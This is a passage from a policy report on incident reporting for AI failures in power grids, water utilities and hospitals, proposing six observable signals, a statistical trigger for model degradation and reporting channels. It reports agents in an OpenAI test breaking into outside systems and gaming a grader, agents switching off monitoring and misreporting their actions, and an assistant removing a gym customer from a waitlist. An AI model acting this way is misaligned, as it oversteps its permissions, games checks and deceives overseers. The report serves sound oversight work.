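The exemption is less convincing for GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved. *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI made it widely available on 9 July, two days before the break-in began. The agents in the test ran a version with fewer safeguards, so OpenAI could argue that the test was still research. The Commission could reasonably reply that a company cannot take a model out of the Act's scope by switching off its safeguards.

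### From a developer to an infrastructure operator

OpenAI's incidents are weak evidence of how often agents will misbehave at a power company or hospital. The test encouraged hacking, some of its tasks may have been impossible, and the agents ran without the safeguards in OpenAI's products. OpenAI measured models on the same test after the incident and found that adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold. OpenAI has an interest in that finding, but the finding is still a good reason not to apply the rate from the test to ordinary use.

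The circumstances that prompted the agents' behavior are less unusual. Of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board during the Hugging Face incident, 93% came from a set of 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. An agent sent to repair a data feed can also face an impossible task, for instance if the fault is in another company's equipment, and may look for a way around the obstacle. Agents in everyday use have already done this on a small scale. Australia's cyber security agency describes an AI assistant that made unapproved changes in a gym's booking system and removed another customer from a waiting list to get its user a place (ASD, 2026).

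The break-in is also a case of specification gaming. The agents were trying to score well on the test, and many kept attacking Hugging Face after they had the answer because they expected the grader to also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the extra effort did not improve their scores. A dosing controller could not plan anything so elaborate, but it can exploit a badly chosen score in a simpler way, as in Case B. None of the incidents involved quiet degradation, so they provide no evidence about Case C.

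An infrastructure operator would probably find it harder than OpenAI did to reconstruct what an agent had done. OpenAI could search billions of past runs and read its agents' reasoning, but it still took almost two months to record the Medicare breach. A utility that buys an agent from a supplier may have only the logs of its own systems.

Infrastructure operators have reporting duties that OpenAI did not have. When agents made OpenAI's internal service fail in July, the company probably did not have to report it. If an agent had caused the same kind of failure in a grid company's control room, and staff had lost all monitoring for 30 minutes, US electricity rules would have required a report, whatever the cause.

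## Which further signals should be reported

Most reporting duties begin once a service has failed or someone has been hurt, but an operator's logs and test results often contain earlier evidence of trouble. Nuclear operators already have to report such evidence. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) describes a US plant whose secondary containment, which helps keep radiation in after a meltdown, was out of service for eight hours in 2024. The company had to notify the regulator even though nothing suggested a meltdown was coming.

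An infrastructure operator could likewise report that an AI agent had switched off an alarm, even if nothing went wrong while it was off. The difficulty is choosing signals that staff can recognise and that will not produce more reports than the regulator can handle.

### Proposals for reporting before harm occurs

Ortega proposes a regime for companies that release the most capable general-purpose AI systems:

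1. Before release, the developer writes a "national security case", a structured argument, with evidence, that the system does not pose an unacceptable risk. One claim might be that the system cannot help a programmer with no security expertise to find and exploit software flaws.
2. After release, any event that weakens one of these claims is an incident, even if it harms nobody.
3. The developer notifies a government agency within 24 hours of discovering the incident.
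4. The agency can investigate, with access to the system if necessary, and can require developers to improve their safeguards.

The main advantage is that the company does much of the thinking in advance. By contrast, the OECD's category of serious AI hazards depends on whether grave harm was a plausible result, and Ortega doubts that an on-call team could always judge this. For example, if someone was about to use the company's system in an attack on a water plant, the team might not include anyone who knew how such plants work.

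However, the regime gives developers a reason to make as few claims as possible. Ortega acknowledges this and suggests that the agency could review each case and insist on broad claims, such as that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. But staff would find it about as hard to judge whether an event weakens a broad claim as to judge whether the event could plausibly lead to harm. Ortega also does not specify how strong the evidence against a claim must be.

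The regime would not cover Cases B and C, because a dosing controller and a hospital prediction model are not frontier systems. Tying reports to claims would still suit both cases well, because their claims can be specific, which makes them much easier to test than claims about national security. The hospital's model was validated at 80% sensitivity, and a measured sensitivity of 70% weakens that claim. The water utility could state, before switching its controller on, that the controller will keep water on target throughout the network. A bad sample from a point not included in the score would then weaken that claim.

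Arnold and Llerena would base reporting on what information is most likely to change how the government or the public understands the risks. Unexpected events would qualify, as would evidence of a failed safeguard or of advanced capabilities in fields such as biology and hacking. Since a short report takes little effort, a law could require one for a wide range of events and require longer disclosures only for narrowly defined ones. Arnold and Llerena also want agencies to be able to revise the list, because some events become less important to report once people understand them.

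This test suits the officials who write the list, but a company could not easily apply it to a single event because the company does not know what the government has already learned. Novelty is also too narrow a test for infrastructure. A report that a fifth hospital's model has lost accuracy would add little to what is known about AI in general, but the regulator would want to know if all five hospitals had bought the same model.

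The escalation criteria that Gomez and colleagues tested are closer to a working procedure. An assessor first asks whether AI was a cause and whether any exclusion applies. Some events then need immediate escalation: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights, and a developer's loss of control. For other events, the assessor looks for earlier incidents with the same root cause, then considers the kind of harm, its severity, its spread across borders and whether it is permanent. Finally, the assessor asks whether a near miss has revealed a fault that other systems may share.

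The criteria escalated five of the ten test incidents, discarded three and produced a lower-level alert for two. One of the alerts concerned Moltbook, a platform for AI agents. Security researchers had opened an exposed database in under three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. The incident did little harm, but an attacker could have done far more with the same flaw.

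The criteria do not consider intent. Gomez and colleagues reason that assessors can rarely establish it early on, and that international rules on disease outbreaks apply whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate. The transmission company's argument about authority in Case A would therefore be irrelevant. Case A might well produce an alert, since other companies may run the same agent with the same permissions. But Gomez and colleagues designed the criteria to identify incidents that need an international response, so a national regulator would probably want lower thresholds. Ten incidents are also a small sample, and the researchers accept that other assessors might have classified some differently.

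### Six signals for infrastructure operators

Engineers need a test they can settle with logs or measurements, and vague rules make it easier for companies to avoid reporting. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews reporting systems in nine US industries, including aviation, nuclear power, rail and healthcare, and cites research on state data-breach laws that exempted encrypted data. Companies did not report breaches in which the thief had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

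The table sets out six signals with tests of this kind.

| Signal | Observable test | Would catch | Likely false alarms | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action outside the assigned task or permissions | Logs show a command to a system that the task or permission list does not include | Case A; Case D, for the company running the agent | Harmless side steps, such as restarting a linked service; vaguely written tasks | Partly published |
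| Unrequested change to monitoring, logs or alarms | A monitor stops or a setting changes, with no matching request on record | Case A; OpenAI's October cases | Routine deletion of old logs; maintenance that nobody recorded | Partly published |
| False account of its own actions | The agent's statement contradicts the logs | One of OpenAI's October cases | Ordinary mistakes; incomplete logs | Partly published |
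| Widening gap between the score and an independent check | The score holds or improves while unscored results worsen at three checks in a row | Case B | Seasonal changes; laboratory errors | Inferred |
| Performance below the validated level | Measured performance falls by more than a set tolerance | Case C | Chance; a change in how staff record diagnoses | Published idea, inferred figures |
| Repeated human overrides for the same reason | Staff correct the system for one recorded reason more than a set number of times a month | Possibly Case C | New staff or policies; personal preferences | Inferred |

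Some of these signals come from existing proposals and law. Gomez and colleagues include a developer's loss of control among the events that need immediate escalation, and Arnold and Llerena argue that loss of control should be reportable even without harm. California's law already covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The tolerance for declining performance follows Gomez and colleagues' proposal for continuing harms. The specific tests are inferences from the four cases and from OpenAI's incidents, as are the signals about independent checks and human overrides, which none of these proposals includes.

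Reporting **actions outside the assigned task** would avoid the question that CIRCIA leaves open in Case A, because it would no longer matter what the agent's account was able to do. A company might respond by writing very broad tasks, so the rule would have to require a list of the systems each agent may change. The rule should also cover commands that a system rejected, since luck or a good safeguard may be all that prevented an outage. To keep the number of reports manageable, it could leave out systems that cannot affect the essential service.

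**An unrequested change to monitoring** is probably the best candidate of the six. It should be fairly rare, and staff can check it against their change records. It is also dangerous whatever caused it, because other faults can go unnoticed while a monitor is off.

Comparing an agent's statement with the logs can reveal a **false account** without deciding whether the agent intended to deceive anyone. But language models make many false statements by mistake, and most would be of little use to a regulator. A false account seems worth reporting only when it concerns a change to an operational system, as when an agent denies having switched off a monitor.

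Suppose the utility in Case B tracked **the gap between the score and an independent check** by sampling unscored points every two weeks. If each result was worse than the last, the utility would have its third bad result in week six, three weeks before the end of the period in the case. It would have to keep these results out of the score, or the controller could learn to do well at the new sampling points too and let water quality drift elsewhere.

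**Repeated overrides** are the weakest signal. A high count may only mean that staff dislike a new tool, and a low count may mean that they have stopped checking it. Managers could also reduce the count by discouraging staff from recording their reasons. It would make more sense for the operator to investigate repeated overrides itself and report any fault it found.

### A trigger for quiet degradation

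A reporting rule for Case C has to distinguish a real decline from chance. One possible trigger would require a report when the model's sensitivity, pooled over two months, is at least 10 percentage points below the validated 80%. The hospital has 100 true cases a month, so each check uses 200. If the model's true sensitivity is still 80%, the 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.055

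That is about 6 percentage points, so chance alone would rarely produce a 10-point fall.

In months three and four, the model's average sensitivity is 71.25%, which is not quite low enough to trigger a report. In months four and five it is 68.75%, which triggers one after month five. By then the model has missed 37.5 more patients than it would have at 80% sensitivity, out of an eventual 90 extra misses. These figures are averages, and chance could easily move the report a month earlier or later. Waiting for final diagnoses would delay it further.

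A more sensitive trigger would fire sooner but produce more false reports. The last column of the table assumes 1,000 hospitals of this size, each with a model that has stayed at 80%.

| Trigger | Fires in Case C after | Extra misses by then | False reports a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points below, over one month | Month 4 | 25 | About 11 |
| 10 points below, over two months | Month 5 | 37.5 | About 0.5 |
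| 5 points below, over two months | Month 3 | 15 | About 50 |

With the 10-point, two-month trigger, the 1,000 hospitals would together send about six false reports a year, compared with about 600 with the 5-point trigger. Changes in how hospitals record diagnoses would add some more in either case. These figures suggest that the threshold largely determines whether wider reporting duties would produce the flood of trivial reports that critics often predict.

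A small hospital with 20 true cases a month would need ten months to collect 200, longer than the whole decline in Case C. A supplier could combine results from many hospitals and notice a general decline much sooner, but a problem at a single hospital would not show in the combined figures. This is a reason to give hospitals and suppliers each part of the duty.

The trigger also depends on a baseline that the supplier may have helped to set. If the validated figure had been 70%, the pooled figure would have had to fall 10 points to 60%, and it never gets that low in the eight months. A supplier could also restore sensitivity by making the model flag many more patients, which would give nurses more false alarms, so the hospital would have to track false alarms as well as misses.

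AI developers, like hospitals, can have an incentive to avoid testing. Arnold and Llerena explain that if a company has to report only what its risk assessments find, and no rule sets a minimum standard for them, it has an incentive to do them poorly or not at all. They recommend minimum requirements for assessments, and suggest letting companies combine and anonymise their reports so that nobody suffers for finding a problem. In Case C, the minimum requirement would be to measure sensitivity every month. For continuing harms, Gomez and colleagues recommend agreeing on the categories of harm, then monitoring them continuously, and only then setting tolerances.

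### What to report and what to keep

A report that an agent failed is of limited use if nobody can find out why. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the possible causes into three groups. System factors include training and the developer's standing instructions. Contextual factors include the task, the tools and the information the agent received. Cognitive errors are observable faults in what the agent did, such as overlooking or misinterpreting something. The term does not imply that the agent thinks like a human.

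In Case A, the agent's excessive permissions would be a contextual factor, and its classification of a running system as unnecessary would be an error of understanding. The company could fix the permissions itself that afternoon. If the error came from the model, only the supplier could correct it, and other customers would need a warning. If an outage report gives the cause as "software failure", the regulator cannot tell which of these problems occurred.

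Ezell and colleagues recommend that a report identify the exact version of the model and system, describe the tools the agent used, and include relevant logs with private information removed. Developers and deployers would keep more sensitive or bulky material, including complete logs, records of changes to the system, and details of how the agent got access to each tool, in case investigators asked for it. Sidhu and colleagues add that a first report should request only what the company can reasonably provide, and let the company mark each answer as known, estimated or unknown.

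Leaving most of the detail with the company would also reduce a security risk. According to Fein and colleagues, some participants at CISA's town halls in June warned against collecting information about many companies' system designs and unfixed weaknesses in one place, where an attacker might find it.

But the company has to keep the logs for long enough. Ezell and colleagues note that in 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers opt out of storage. They recommend a similar default period, with longer storage where incidents are more likely or could be more severe. Thirty days would be too short for many of the failures discussed here. OpenAI recorded the Medicare breach 54 days after it happened, and the water in Case B drifts for nine weeks. Critical infrastructure clearly seems to need longer storage.

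### Near misses and the fear of blame

Near misses are useful partly because they are so common. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. They also cite an estimate that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harmful events. These figures differ widely and neither is about AI, but on either one, a duty to report every near miss could overwhelm an agency. At the higher rate, an agency that received 100 reports of harm a year could expect up to 30,000 reports of near misses.

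Most near-miss systems are voluntary. The best known is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than two million reports since 1975. NASA runs it for the aviation regulator and removes identifying details from the reports. With some exceptions, the regulator cannot use the reports to punish anyone. Wei and Heim attribute much of the system's success to these guarantees and to the regulator's early efforts to involve the industry.

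The same model failed on the railways, where the regulator set up a similar programme, also run by NASA. Only 23 of 800 railroad companies took part, and some withdrew because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim suspect that AI developers would be hard to recruit too, since they compete intensely and have been reluctant to share technical information. Infrastructure operators may be more willing. Two water utilities in different cities, for example, don't compete for customers, and each would benefit from hearing about a fault in a controller they both use.

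Fear of liability still gives operators a good reason not to report near misses. A utility that reports its agent's mistake may give regulators and future plaintiffs evidence they would not otherwise have. Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems both help an industry learn and hold companies accountable, because people are reluctant to report honestly to an agency that may fine them.

Separate systems for near misses and harmful failures would largely avoid this conflict. If a control system rejected an agent's shutdown command, the company could report the attempt without risking a penalty. If the command succeeded and the control room lost its monitoring, as in Case A, the ordinary outage rules would apply. A company that hides a harmful failure by calling it a near miss should not be protected from penalties.

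### Three ways to collect the signals

Governments could widen their cyber incident reporting rules, add a question about AI to existing outage reports, or create a separate channel for near misses and other early signals.

| Route | Case A | Case B | Case C | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wider cyber rules | Yes | Only if they cover wrong behaviour | Only if they cover wrong behaviour | Only if they drop the need for actual harm |
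| AI question on outage reports | Yes, where an outage rule applies | No | No | No |
| Separate channel | Yes | Yes, if the utility checks unscored points | Yes, if the hospital measures sensitivity | Yes |

Widening cyber rules would use existing agencies and penalties. In the United States, Congress would have to amend CIRCIA, and companies would resist. They already object to the number of reports that the proposed definition would produce, even though it covers only unauthorised acts. Before the town halls, CISA asked for examples of incidents that should not count as substantial, according to *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements*. Officials at the town halls then asked for objective criteria. A signal that staff can check against a log or a number would meet that request much better than a general duty to report AI malfunctions.

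Companies also have good reason to complain about duplicate duties. GAO, Congress's audit office, found at least 125 reporting requirements in 80 of the 117 federal cybersecurity regulations in force in June 2026. According to Cybersecurity Dive, GAO warned that CIRCIA would make the duplication worse unless agencies harmonised their rules. CIRCIA lets a company skip a report to CISA if it has already given another agency substantially similar information on a similar timetable. But Fein and colleagues point out that the proposed rule did not identify any existing requirement that would qualify.

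In Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026), National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross says that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements. Companies cannot judge the result until the government publishes the rule.

A cyber agency may also be the wrong recipient for Cases B and C. Wei and Heim observe that sharing details of a security flaw can be risky, whereas sharing details of a safety hazard is essential for others to learn from it. An agency used to protecting information about attacks might be slow to tell other hospitals about a declining model. It would also need medical advice to judge whether the decline mattered.

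**Adding a question about AI to outage reports** is the easiest option. The company already has to report the outage, so the question adds very little work and no second reporting duty. The form could have a field for whether an AI system was involved, with "unknown" as a possible answer, and fields for the product and version. A regulator could then match reports from different companies that involved the same product.

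Two recent examples suggest that agencies can change or share forms without much trouble. Ampyx Cyber notes that US electricity companies can already use the Department of Energy's disturbance form to report under CIP-008, the grid's cyber standard. CISA introduced a new reporting form, which Mascellino describes as a response to years of feedback, while a larger rule was still pending. However, a question on an outage form would not capture failures that cause no outage, so this option helps only with Case A.

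**A separate channel** is the only one of the three that suits all six signals, but the railway programme shows the risk of making it entirely voluntary. A partial mandate might work better. Operators would have to report unrequested changes to monitoring and falls in performance beyond a set tolerance, because both should be fairly rare and easy to verify. Reporting the other signals could be voluntary, with the same legal protection. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports for events that do not need an urgent response, and a quarterly summary would probably be enough for most of these.

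The channel's host would need enough staff and expertise to use the reports. Arnold and Llerena warn that if reports sit in an agency with little authority, society bears the burden of reporting without getting most of the benefit. CISA's capacity has been in doubt, although Geller reported in September that it was about to recruit (*CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*, 2026). New staff might not know much about dosing controllers or clinical models.

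Few countries have an AI incident reporting system that others could copy. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed public information on 24 countries and found that only around a quarter had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. About two-thirds had similarly stable arrangements for identifying and monitoring risks, so many governments may be better prepared to watch for problems than to collect reports of them.

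A separate channel would be easier for operators to use if it worked like the US Coast Guard's National Response Center. The center is a single point of contact for reports of pollution, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, and it passes each report to the agency responsible. A similar desk for AI failures could send a report about a drifting hospital model to the medical device regulator and one about a rogue repair agent to the energy department. The operator would report once, without first having to decide whether it had a cyber incident, a safety problem or neither.
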